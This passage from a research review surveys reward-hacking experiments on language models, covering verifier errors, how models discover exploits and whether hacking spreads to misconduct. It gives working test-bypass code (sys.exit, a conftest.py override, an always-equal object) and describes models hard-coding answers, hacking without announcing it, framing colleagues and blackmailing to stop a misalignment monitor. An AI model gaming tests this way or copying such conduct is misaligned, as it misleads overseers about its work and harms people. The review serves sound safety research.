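Suppose V is 0.5. If 16 of the 64 problems accept "17", they push the answer up by 16 × 0.5 = 8 and the other 48 push it down by 24, so it becomes rarer. If all 64 accept it, the push is 32 upwards. Sharing can therefore suppress an error that few problems accept and amplify one that many accept. The same comparison applies between the hackable share and the honest success rate. As V rises during training, more problems must accept a wrong answer for it to keep spreading, so it can spread early and fade later.

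The results broadly fit this reasoning. After 400 steps, the hack fraction had fallen to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, and had risen from 12.8% to 16.0% when all problems shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% and 84.0%, respectively. The rise is not reliable by itself, since one of the ten runs reached 56% and the median was 11%. The result was clearer with GRPO and groups of eight, where the hack fraction rose by an average of 66 percentage points when all problems shared the wrong answer and fell by 10 when none did. At the largest learning rates, though, wrong answers spread even when each worked on only one problem.

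To check that sharing the network across problems was responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy. The hack fraction then hardly depended on how many problems accepted the same answer. Where the model made its mistakes also mattered. In the main runs, earlier training had concentrated each wrong answer on the problems that accepted it, so the other problems did less to suppress it. When the researchers started from networks that gave a wrong answer about equally often on every problem, training suppressed that answer unless every problem accepted it.

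This matters for repairing verifiers. In another test, the verifier accepted two wrong answers per problem, one common to all 64 problems and one specific to each. Removing either the common answer or the specific ones closes 64 loopholes, but accuracy was 8 points higher when the common answer was removed, and 38 points higher at a larger learning rate. The model earned at least 97% of the possible reward in both cases, so the training reward did not reveal the difference. Parameter sharing probably explains little of the 8-point gap, because a model without shared parameters still showed a 6-point gap.

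Two problems in this experiment share an error only if they accept the same string. A language model can use the same method on different problems, such as overwriting a test file, while writing different text each time. Li and colleagues suggest that such sharing explains why hacking spread in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game but not in Zhang's experiment with flawed tests, though they have not measured it in either.

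### Training on tests that were already flawed

Zhang studied accidental verifier errors by training two copies of a small Qwen model on 250 Python exercises, one with the original tests and the other with much larger test sets. Zhang registered the analysis before collecting the results. The original tests would count as harmless if the copy trained with them had a pass rate on new problems less than 1.5 points below the other's, even at the upper confidence limit for the gap, and if wrong programs that passed the tests did not account for a growing share of the reward.

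Both conditions held. After 400 steps the gap was 0.20 points, with an upper limit of 0.75. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a change within the margin of error. However, both copies improved by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 would still be more than a third of the gain.

Zhang also registered a test of whether a small audit could show before training where false positives would occur. The audit sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger ones. On the exercises it flagged, 46% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2% on the rest.

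Some of these apparent false positives were faults in the larger tests. Two attempts to validate the labels on small samples failed before training results were available, so Zhang classified all 2,821 cases by written rules. About 48% (interval 36% to 61%) were programs with real bugs. The figure was 69% under the first set of rules, and it fell as Zhang found more cases where the fault was not in the program.

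The bugs mostly predated the training. Zhang examined 11 wrong outputs that kept earning reward, and nine of them were at least as common in the untrained models' false positives as in the trained models'. Training could have reinforced these errors, because in about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every passing program was a false positive, so false positives received all the positive advantage. But the errors' share did not grow. Zhang also found that errors that work on only one exercise persisted, although by Li and colleagues' reasoning they should become rarer.

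The main findings recurred in small DeepSeek and Llama models. Zhang also trained both for 800 steps and again saw no growth. This is good evidence of no growth in DeepSeek, but the Llama runs would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. One possible sign of harm in Qwen did not recur in DeepSeek. On new exercises with weak original tests, the Qwen copy trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse than the other Qwen copy, but the DeepSeek copy trained on the original tests did 1.4 points better than its counterpart.

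### When reward rises and correctness falls

In Zhang's runs, false positives inflated the reward without measurably reducing what the models learned. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the effect is worse and correctness declines. They assume that the verifier never changes and accepts every right answer. Let p be the share of answers that it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then

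correctness = p(1 − q)

Training raises p. If p goes from 50% to 70% while q goes from 20% to 50%, correctness falls from 40% to 35% even though reward has risen by 20 points. At any moment, correctness falls if

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

At the starting point in this example, raising acceptance (p) by one point adds 0.8 points of correctness, and raising q by one point removes 0.5. Correctness therefore falls if q rises more than 1.6 times as much as p.

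Whether q rises depends on two effects. The first, which Moya and colleagues call hack bias, comes from the hacks' own contribution to the update. It always favours hacking and tends to strengthen as hacks make up more of the accepted answers. The second, leakage, occurs when the changes that make right answers more common than rejected ones help hacks even more. Learning to copy a hint in the prompt could have this effect. Leakage can also be negative, and if it outweighs the hack bias, q falls.

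Because hack bias involves feedback, the share of accepted answers that are wrong at the start affects whether correctness improves. In a simple simulation, correctness improved throughout when this share was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and declined from the beginning when it was 50%.

The researchers then trained a language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint always passed. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of right answers and hacks, plus some answers that the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. This set-up strongly favoured hacking, since the exploit was easy,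 common from the start and effective on every problem.

A developer who saw only the rewards would have thought that training had gone well. Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, no analysis of the training record can reliably distinguish this case from one in which every accepted answer is right, because the rewards and updates would be identical in both. Separate checks of accepted answers supply the missing information. When the researchers checked a random quarter of these answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the model's test answers were right. Their checks were always accurate, but a developer's may not be.

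## Why some models find the exploit and others do not

EleutherAI tried to train models to hack with reinforcement learning on its roughly 750 coding problems, which have 26 types of exploit and disguised hints, but mostly failed. The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, gave them single attempts or repeated attempts with feedback, and varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models still learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In the run that EleutherAI plots, the gap between the insecure and secure verifiers' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward, so most of the extra reward came from programs that passed both verifiers.

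### Similar ability, different habits

EleutherAI then switched to ordinary fine-tuning. It trained several models on 371 examples covering 13 exploit types, then tested them on 13 other types. It compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

| Fine-tuned model | New exploits found when asked to look | New exploits found when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | About 35% | Under 5% |
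| GPT-OSS-20B | About 35% | About 25% |

Both models could find about a third of the exploits, but only GPT-OSS often used them without being asked. EleutherAI tentatively suggests that this is why the Qwen models learned to hack so slowly during reinforcement learning. If a model does not carry the habit over from one exploit to the next, it has to learn each of the 26 exploit types almost from scratch.

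In a follow-up study, EleutherAI found that GPT-OSS-20B hacked in about 3 in 10,000 attempts at the very start of fine-tuning, even with the hints. If Qwen started at a similar rate, a batch of 256 rollouts would contain a hack about once every 13 steps. If the 26 types were equally common, each would appear about once every 340 steps. In the test-overwriting environment, where every problem had the same loophole, a hack would occur once every four steps at the untrained model's hack rate.

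At least some Qwen models can learn to hack this way. In every run in *Steering RL Training*, Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite the tests without being instructed to hack. EleutherAI had dropped the same model from its fine-tuning study because the model failed to find many of the exploits.

### Telling the model about the exploits

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, gave models knowledge of the exploits before or during training. They used difficult programming-contest problems and three exploits from Anthropic's original experiment, each of which worked on every problem. A program could call `sys.exit(0)` before the tests ran, or add a file named `conftest.py` that made the testing software report every test as passed. It could also return an object that claims to equal anything:

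```python
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def solution(input_str):
    return AlwaysEqual()
```

When the test compares this object with the expected answer, the comparison comes out true.

In one set of runs, the researchers trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS with a system prompt that described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. All four models learned to hack with most of the settings tried, although one run of the larger Olmo model learned to hack and then stopped. The researchers could not get GPT-OSS-120B to hack consistently. For the larger Olmo model, detailed descriptions in English produced hacking more reliably than code or subtle hints.

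In another set of experiments, the researchers used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented documents to implant knowledge. They generated about 70,000 news articles, research papers, blog posts and other texts describing the exploits, and trained each model on them twice. After some ordinary instruction training, the models went through reinforcement learning with prompts that did not mention the exploits. Each model had two runs. All four runs of the two Olmo models learned to hack, and none of the four runs of the two GPT-OSS models did. If all eight runs had been equally likely to hack and four did, those four would all belong to one model family about 3% of the time.

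The documents taught the models about the exploits without making them much more likely to cheat. The document-trained models mentioned one of the three exploits 25% to 30% of the time when asked general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. On coding tasks with no description of the exploits, the document-trained models used them very rarely, and the original models never did. This gave reinforcement learning at least a few hacks to reward, but the researchers still had to encourage exploration by using larger groups of rollouts and letting each update raise the probability of rare outputs further.

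Because of a configuration mistake, document-trained models in some runs also received the prompt that described the exploits. All of these models learned to hack, including GPT-OSS. The GPT-OSS models could therefore carry out the exploits and learn from the reward. In the runs with documents alone, they probably tried the exploits too rarely to learn them.

The two families also started from different stages of training. The Olmo models had completed only their initial training on text, while OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS to reason and follow instructions. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of model family from that of earlier training.

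### Four models with the same recipe

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 14B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, using the same three kinds of exploit. For the document runs, they started every model from its base version and gave it the same set of about 49,000 documents, the same instruction training and 500 steps of GRPO. They also removed from the instruction data any examples that mentioned the exploits.

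All four models learned to hack, but they favoured different exploits. Gemma and Llama mostly ended the test process early, while the larger Qwen model mostly added a `conftest.py` file. The smaller Qwen model also ended the process early, but started later and did so less often. When the prompt described the exploits instead, all four mostly ended the process early, so a model's preference depended partly on how it learned about the exploits.

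The Qwen models also hard-coded expected answers. The researchers' stricter check used the same test inputs, so these programs passed it and did not count as hacks. The reported rates therefore understate how much the Qwen models cheated.

Two of the models, the larger Qwen and Gemma, also went through reinforcement learning without the documents. Afterwards they rarely passed even the flawed tests, although any of the three exploits would have worked. This is good evidence that the documents helped the models discover the exploits.

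Llama-3.1-8B's results are a reason not to rank model families by how readily they hack. The model learned to hack in these experiments, but in Khalifa and colleagues' arithmetic game its hack rate stayed near zero even after it had trained on cheating examples.

### Finding exploits without being told

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of hackable coding environments, without using documents or descriptions of the exploits. GPT-OSS-120B found its first exploits fairly easily, although it had failed to learn hacking from documents in Golechha and colleagues' experiment.

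Kimi also learned to hack, but it was less prone to it at the start. In one environment, GPT-OSS learned to skip all the tests by changing the testing software's settings, but Kimi never found this exploit. The researchers had more trouble finding good training settings for Kimi, so the difference may come from the training rather than the model.

| Experiment | Models | Exploits | Help in finding them | Learned to hack? |
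|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Qwen3-8B and 14B | 26 types, one per problem | Disguised hints | Slowly or not at all |
| *Steering RL Training* | Qwen3-4B | One, on every problem | Name of the test function | Yes |
| Golechha and colleagues, prompts | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Three, on every problem | Descriptions | Yes, at most settings |
| Golechha and colleagues, documents | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Three, on every problem | About 70,000 documents | Olmo only |
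| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma and Llama | Three, on every problem | Descriptions or documents | Yes |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 | Many | A curriculum | Yes, but Kimi missed one |

### Testing the explanations

Ease of discovery explains much of this pattern. A model trying to be helpful may write its own `run_tests` function that happens to check nothing. It is much less likely to stumble on an exploit that reads the expected answer out of the verifier's memory. EleutherAI's follow-up supports this distinction. When EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B to hack, the first exploits to appear on new problems were simple ones, such as inserting a string that switches off the tests. Four other types, mostly more complicated, appeared only after the overall hack rate reached about 1%. Most of the early successful hacks came without any reasoning about cheating,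 so they looked accidental.

Lyu and colleagues found a similar contrast with faulty judges. Without planted patterns, their small Qwen model never learned to exploit the judge. When they built a judge with a far broader loophole, accepting every answer that had no box around it, exploitation began at about step 150.

The number of exploits seems to matter less than how many problems each one works on. Yudelson and Ivanov's environments contained many exploits, and they tried to ensure that no single one worked everywhere. But GPT-OSS found one that worked almost everywhere, replacing the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reports success. EleutherAI's separate verifiers block such shortcuts, so a Qwen model that learned one exploit there would gain nothing from it on most other problems.

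Hints and descriptions help models find an exploit because they make the first attempts more common, even when the prompt forbids the exploit it describes. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the prompt, and it learned to hack with all of them, soonest when asked to hack and latest when asked not to. Hu and colleagues also found that prohibitions only delayed and modestly reduced hacking. A developer who lists known exploits in order to ban them may therefore give the model knowledge it lacked.

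A curriculum that gives the model easy exploits before hard ones could work similarly. Suppose practice on easy exploits raises the attempt rate on a harder one from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. A batch of 256 rollouts would then contain 2.6 attempts on average instead of 0.08. This works only if the habit carries over between exploits, and EleutherAI's fine-tuning results suggest that is more likely for GPT-OSS than for Qwen. Yudelson and Ivanov used a curriculum for this purpose but report no run without one, so its effect is unknown.

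The KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from its starting behaviour, is a weaker explanation. If training maximised the reward minus β times this penalty, the final odds of hacking against an honest failure would be

final odds = starting odds × e^(d/β)

where d is the extra reward for hacking. In Golechha and colleagues' environment, passing the tests was worth 4 points. With β at 0.02, the strongest penalty in their main runs, the odds would grow by a factor of e^200. GRPO rescales rewards, so this number is only a rough guide, but a penalty of this size clearly leaves a strong incentive to hack. It can still slow the learning, and the larger Olmo model did learn to hack faster with smaller penalties. The penalty also cannot explain why GPT-OSS failed to learn from the documents, because those runs had none. Hu and colleagues' document runs did have one, and all four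 models hacked.

Task difficulty probably contributed too. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking, especially from the stronger models, after they moved to harder problems and kept those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of the time. A strong model may look resistant to hacking only because it can earn the reward by solving the problems. Task difficulty cannot fully explain why GPT-OSS failed to learn to hack with documents, since it learned to hack in the same environment when the prompt described the exploits.

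Earlier training is the hardest factor to assess. It could have made GPT-OSS less likely to try an exploit it had only read about, but Yudelson and Ivanov's model had the same training from OpenAI and found exploits unaided. After training GPT-OSS on the documents, Golechha and colleagues also gave it another round of instruction training, which may have weakened any existing tendency to hack. Training the released model in their environment without the documents or the extra instruction training would test this.

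### When the exploit is the obvious move

A model has little trouble finding an exploit if it is the first thing the model tries. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small puzzles from 2017. The model moves around a grid and earns a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the designers wanted. The prompt shows the grid and the possible moves but does not state the goal.

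In Boat Race, the model is meant to complete laps of a track, but it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Models of every size learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. For the two largest, the visible reward settled at about 22, while the hidden score ended near 0. None of the models did well on either measure before training, so the gap between the two came from reinforcement learning.

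The researchers attribute this to a failure of exploration, because the models never tried completing laps. But the reward provided little incentive to do so. The much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking, without any training on the puzzle, completed laps and scored 48 on the hidden measure, but its visible reward was 24, just two points more than the exploit earned.

In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut crosses a tile that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. The models learned to take the shortcut. Visible reward exceeded the hidden score by about 15 points in both successful 7-billion-parameter runs and in the 14-billion-parameter run, which the researchers had to stop early.

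Çağatan and Zhao then tried several ways of getting the models to explore. A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two did not help, and neither did a training method that gives credit to individual steps. They also added an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for varying its choices. A small bonus changed nothing in the puzzles where models exploited the reward, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

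The effect of exploration therefore depends on what is hard to find. Exploration helped the Olmo models discover rare exploits they had read about, but it did not lead the gridworld models away from an exploit they had already found. The gridworld results are weaker evidence about deliberate cheating, because a model that does not know the goal cannot knowingly choose the exploit over the task.

### Missing failures and a fairer comparison

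Published experiments probably make hacking look easier to produce than it is. A reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's post commented that several earlier attempts to cause broad misbehaviour by teaching models to hack had failed and were never published. Those attempts concerned the effects of learning to hack, but researchers have the same reason not to publish runs in which hacking never starts. EleutherAI's report is useful because it includes such a result.

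Selection also happens within published projects. Golechha and colleagues changed the problems, prompts and exploration settings until hacking became consistent, and EleutherAI decided to move from Qwen to GPT-OSS because it wanted a model that would hack. These are sensible choices for studying hacking once it occurs. But if each version of an experiment has a 30% chance of producing hacking, a team that tries five versions has an 83% chance of seeing it at least once. The share of teams that report hacking would then be a poor measure of how often an ordinary training run leads to it.

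A fair comparison of families would start every model at the same stage of training and give it the same documents, prompts, exploits and number of rollouts. Hu and colleagues did most of this in their document runs. They also used the same learning rate throughout, which may have suited some models better than others. Researchers could instead give each family the same amount of tuning and choose its settings by performance in the sound environment, so that they don't select for hacking.

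Researchers cannot hold both the problems and their difficulty fixed when models differ in ability. They could run the comparison twice, once with the same problems for every model and once with problems chosen for each model so that all models solve them equally often. They would also need several seeds.

Most importantly, researchers should measure how often each model attempts each exploit before reinforcement learning. If models with equal starting rates then learn to hack at very different speeds, the families respond differently to the reward. If they learn at the same speed, the families differ mainly in how often they make the first attempts. The count should include exploits the researchers did not plant, or a model that hard-codes answers could look more honest than one that stops the tests.

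## What the trained models do outside the training environment

A model that has learned to exploit a loophole may also behave differently outside its training environment. Researchers have tested whether such models hack new tasks of the same kind, hack different kinds of tasks, and misbehave when there is no reward to gain.

Researchers can measure hacking on similar tasks with ImpossibleBench, which alters problems from the programming benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench so that the tests contradict the task and a program can pass only by cheating. School of Reward Hacks covers different kinds of task, and only 100 of its 1,073 prompts involve code. Each prompt states a scoring rule that a model could game. For example, one asks for a thank-you note and scores it by counting phrases such as "grateful".

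The misconduct tests do not give the model a score to gain. In Frame Colleague, the model is a trading assistant and learns from emails that its firm will expand the AI trading program if one more human manager is caught breaking securities rules. The model can invent a violation. In Monitor Disruption, a company is about to switch on a system that detects misaligned AI, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to prevent this. Other tests ask questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Researchers call broad misbehaviour of this sort emergent misalignment when it appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

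A model that hard-codes the expected outputs on an unfamiliar programming problem may only be reusing a technique from training. Such reuse is much less likely to explain why a model frames a colleague, so each of the three measurements needs its own evidence.

### Many exploits, none described beforehand

Yudelson and Ivanov measured all three after training GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 on their varied hackable coding environments. The training tasks included fixing bugs, rebuilding part of a software library, and solving competition problems. GPT-OSS often wrote a phrase such as "let's cheat" in its reasoning before hacking, while Kimi hacked without ever announcing it.

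On new coding tasks, both models tried to hack much more often than before training, and succeeded more often. The same was true on School of Reward Hacks, including the parts that do not involve software, and in a test where the model plays against the chess program Stockfish and can cheat to win. In another new environment, the model could speed up a computation by acquiring more processors than it was allowed. It hacked more often as training went on, mostly by doing the long calculations before the timer started and reusing the results, an exploit the researchers had not expected.

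In other environments, the models hacked much less than the researchers expected. One environment, a maze, kept its reward function in a file that the model could have found by looking around. The model rarely looked, but the few times it found the file, it exploited the flaw in the reward function. The models generally tried the first exploit they thought of and then stopped, even when it failed.

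A model can therefore have a low hack rate in a new environment either because it rarely finds the loophole or because it rarely uses the loophole after finding it. In the maze attempts, the models seem to have rarely found the loophole but used it whenever they did. Yudelson and Ivanov mention that their training slightly penalised long answers, which may have discouraged the models from searching.

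The tests of misconduct showed almost nothing. The researchers ran six tests from Anthropic's original study, including Monitor Disruption, and the scores were about zero before and after training. The one exception was that Kimi sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, but it had done so before training too. Questions about the models' goals and opinions showed no change either, and neither did Petri, a tool in which one AI model questions another in long conversations and looks for bad behaviour. (The researchers report Petri results only for GPT-OSS.)

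Both models are capable of emergent misalignment despite these results. They developed it when Yudelson and Ivanov fine-tuned them on insecure code, the method that first produced the effect in other models.

The study compares the trained models only with the untrained ones, because it has no copy of either model trained in sound environments. Some of the rise in hacking could therefore come from reinforcement learning on code in general. The missing comparison matters little for misconduct scores that stayed near zero. The researchers also say that longer or better-tuned runs might have produced more consistent reward-seeking.

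### Forbidding the hack while rewarding it

Yudelson and Ivanov also deliberately tried to produce misalignment. They added prompts that forbade hacking while the environments still rewarded it, reasoning that a model trained to disobey such an instruction might become worse in other ways. In one prompt, they called circumventing the developer's intent "one of the clearest signs of a broken, misaligned model".

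Reward and hacking dropped briefly, then recovered. After about 50 steps with the prohibition, the model hacked slightly more on ImpossibleBench, but its misconduct scores had hardly changed. In the transcripts the researchers read, the models never mentioned the prohibition.

The model had already learned to hack before the prohibition was added, so this arm does not show what happens when a model first learns to hack despite instructions not to. The AI Security Institute's reproduction of Anthropic's experiment comes closer to testing that, because its prompted runs included, from the start, a description of three exploits and a request not to use them.

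### Misalignment scores in the reproduction

Golechha and colleagues began with Anthropic's six misalignment tests but found the original judges unreliable on smaller open models, because they counted gibberish, evasive answers and philosophical discussion as misaligned. The researchers replaced them with one strict judge, Claude Opus 4.6, which flags only clear signs of misalignment such as evil intent, deception or deliberate harm. They also dropped two tests, one about the model's goals, because open models often replied that they had none, and one that required decoding a message, because most of the models could not do it.

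The table gives the results for the four runs in which the model learned to hack from synthetic documents alone. The open-ended questions come from the original study of emergent misalignment, and the alignment questions are about the model's attitudes.

| Model and seed | Open-ended questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
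| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% | 5.7% |

The reported averages equal the sum of the four rates divided by six, so the two dropped tests seem to count as zeros. Dividing by four would give 19.3% for the first run instead of 12.8%. Either way, the average is a poor summary, because Frame Colleague alone accounts for 84% of the first run's total.

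The two Olmo 7B seeds differ by 26 percentage points on Frame Colleague. If each rate comes from 100 samples, which seems likely because the rates are whole percentages, the gap is nearly four times its standard error, so the two training runs probably produced models that behave differently. An experiment with only one run could have found either rate.

The no-hack baseline went through the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled. Olmo 32B's average misalignment score was significantly higher than its baseline's. Olmo 7B had the highest scores, but its increase was less certain because its baseline had also become slightly more misaligned. On Frame Colleague alone, both models scored significantly higher than their baselines.

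In the prompted runs, most models scored higher than the baseline on Monitor Disruption and Frame Colleague, but GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed. The highest averages Golechha and colleagues list for their main prompted runs are 4.0% to 6.4%. The form of misconduct varied by model. GPT-OSS-20B scored 18% on Monitor Disruption and 4% on Frame Colleague, while Olmo 32B scored 7% and 27%.

The runs in some of these comparisons differ in more than the loophole. The prompted baseline used a KL penalty of 0.02, whereas several of the hacking runs used a smaller penalty or none. In the researchers' tests, runs without the penalty showed more misalignment. With the penalty, models often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then hacked anyway, which could also make misconduct harder for a judge to recognise. The researchers also chose by hand which checkpoint to test, usually one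 just after hacking peaked.

The documents alone, before any reinforcement learning, significantly raised the average for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Comparing the trained models with the original, untrained ones would therefore overstate how much misconduct came from learning to hack.

In the runs that combined the documents with the prompts, Olmo 7B learned to hack and its misconduct increased, reaching 71% on Frame Colleague with one seed and 44% with the other. GPT-OSS-120B learned the same exploits in these runs, but its average misconduct rate fell significantly.

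An increase of a few points is not negligible on this scale, since Olmo 32B's average rose by only about four points when Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned it directly on insecure code. But none of their models misbehaved consistently across the tests, and they hand-picked their most disturbing transcripts.

### Five runs per condition in Llama

Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on altered programming problems with two described exploits, and trained control models in a patched version of the environment. They ran each condition five times, or four times when the model had first trained on synthetic documents. Each run lasted only 24 steps, and by the end the models that learned to hack did so almost every time.

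The misalignment score averages ten numbers: the rate of Monitor Disruption, the rate of Frame Colleague, and eight Petri ratings from 101 scenarios. Some ratings cover serious behavior, such as helping with harmful requests, but one covers whether the model did something "disappointing". A score of 0.3 therefore does not mean that the model misbehaved 30% of the time. At least two of the scenarios are about reward hacking, so the score does not measure only unrewarded misconduct.

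Misalignment rose as models learned to hack, and it did not rise in runs where they never learned to hack. Inoculation prompting removed most of this effect. It uses a prompt that describes hacking as acceptable, either because passing the grading script is the only goal or because hacks will help developers find flaws. Models trained this way still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had not.

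Golechha and colleagues did not find this benefit in their reproduction. Their highest scores on Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption came from runs with inoculation prompts. But they trained only one Olmo 7B model with each prompt, and two seeds of that model had differed by 26 points on Frame Colleague under identical settings, so their result is too uncertain to count as a contradiction.

Jose and Stastny mainly wanted to know whether documents could have the same effect as the prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that present reward hacking as helpful to developers. Afterwards the model spoke well of hacking, defended that view in debate, and approved of its own hacks. Yet when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than hacking models trained without the documents. Its individual runs scored 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The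 permutation test gave a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with so few runs.

Much of that gap existed before the model learned to hack. The documents alone raised Monitor Disruption from about 0 to about 0.9. With the other nine numbers included, the score before reinforcement learning comes to about 0.36 with the documents and 0.24 without them. The document-trained model therefore started at the top of the range that the other hacking models reached.

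Leaving out Monitor Disruption gives a fairer comparison.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama with documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Training the document-trained model in the patched environment, the control, raised its score only to 0.334. The score was roughly 0.10 higher when the model learned to hack, which is good evidence that hacking contributed to the increase.

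The evidence from the original Llama is weaker on this measure. Its increase of 0.033 is no larger than the document-trained model's increase after training with nothing to exploit, and is the same as the increase from the documents alone. The permutation tests that Jose and Stastny report compare different groups of hacking models, so they do not show whether the original Llama became more misaligned than its patched control.

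The control may also be weak, because the patched environment may have kept the wrong expected answers. If it did, the control models would resemble an untrained model more than one that had learned to program honestly.

Training documents about hacking can affect what else changes in a model when it learns to hack. In a further experiment, the researchers wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems that exploit loopholes also tend to judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, a model trained on these documents clearly more often answered ethical questions by judging actions this way. Neither the documents nor learning to hack had this effect alone.

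### Character training and ordinary bug fixing

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, reused some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments to train GPT-OSS-20B. They also trained versions that had first gone through character training, in which the model learns to follow a written constitution. One of the constitution's five rules was never to game an evaluation. In one version, the model follows the rules because the constitution assigns them (which the researchers call "assigned rules"), and in another because they serve American interests ("value-grounded rules").

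Each run had 50 steps, with eight attempts at each of 40 tasks per step. Afterwards the researchers tested the models on ImpossibleBench with its strictest prompt, which tells the model to stop and report any test that contradicts the task. The hack rate of plain GPT-OSS-20B rose from 3% to 38% on the altered LiveCodeBench problems. It also rose slightly on the altered SWE-bench tasks, to about 19% judging by the researchers' count of hacks.

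As a control, the researchers trained the two character-trained versions on bug-fixing tasks that were not deliberately hackable, restoring the original tests before grading.

| Model | Hack rate after bug fixing | Hack rate after hackable environments |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% |
| Value-grounded rules | 6.4% | 13% |

These are rates on the altered LiveCodeBench problems. The difference is very large for the assigned-rules model but much less certain for the other, since each control is a single run. On the altered SWE-bench tasks, training on bug fixing lowered hacking below its starting rate in both models. Ordinary training on code therefore probably does not explain why hacking spread to similar tasks. However, the control's tasks differ from the hackable ones, so it is not a matched sound environment, and plain GPT-OSS-20B had no control.

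On School of Reward Hacks, which covers different kinds of task from the training environment, plain GPT-OSS-20B hacked often before training and slightly more afterward. The character-trained models hacked about half as often, even after learning to hack in code. But the bug-fixing control, which had no planted loophole, also raised the assigned-rules model's rate from 23% to 30%. Some of the hacking on different tasks can therefore arise without a loophole in training, perhaps because further training weakens the earlier character training.

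The researchers also mixed questions about the constitution into the hackable training. This lowered hacking on School of Reward Hacks to about 25%, from 37% when they mixed in ordinary chat instead, but did not lower it on ImpossibleBench. Rewarding the models for following the rule in conversation changed how they behaved in conversation, but they still learned to break it in the coding environments.

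Khursheed and colleagues found little misconduct beyond hacking. In one test, at most one of the 200 answers (0.5%) showed serious misalignment after each training run. In another, where a model can leak documents, blackmail someone or let a person die, harmful actions were only slightly more common after training in the hackable environment.

A third test pressures a model to say something it believes to be false. The value-grounded model lied in 18.2% of cases before training, 20.0% after learning to hack, and 22.7% after training on ordinary bug fixing instead, which was the control. For the assigned-rules model, the rates were 18.6%, 29.4% and 25.2%. More than half of that model's increase of nearly eleven points after hackable training also appeared after bug fixing. Without the control, the whole increase might have seemed to result from hacking.

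In another experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Within 60 steps, the share of these requests that plain GPT-OSS-20B answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82%, but it hardly changed for the same requests in ordinary wording. This training also made every version take harmful actions more often in the test with leaks and blackmail. The test can therefore detect a change in this model, so the small change after hacking is more informative.

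### Which differences the designs can explain

All four studies found some hacking on unfamiliar tasks or misconduct outside the training environment. Khalifa and colleagues also found that, with reinforcement learning, hacking spread from their arithmetic game to other programming tasks. The results differ most on misconduct that earned no reward.

| Study | Models | Exploits | Earlier knowledge of them | Comparison | Misconduct without reward |
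|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5 | Many | None supplied | Untrained models | Near zero |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes each | Three | Descriptions, documents or both | Same training without the exploits | Higher in some models, mainly on two tests |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Two | Descriptions, with or without documents | Patched environment | Higher, especially with documents |
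| Khursheed and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, with and without character training | Many | None supplied | Bug fixing, for character-trained versions | Little change |

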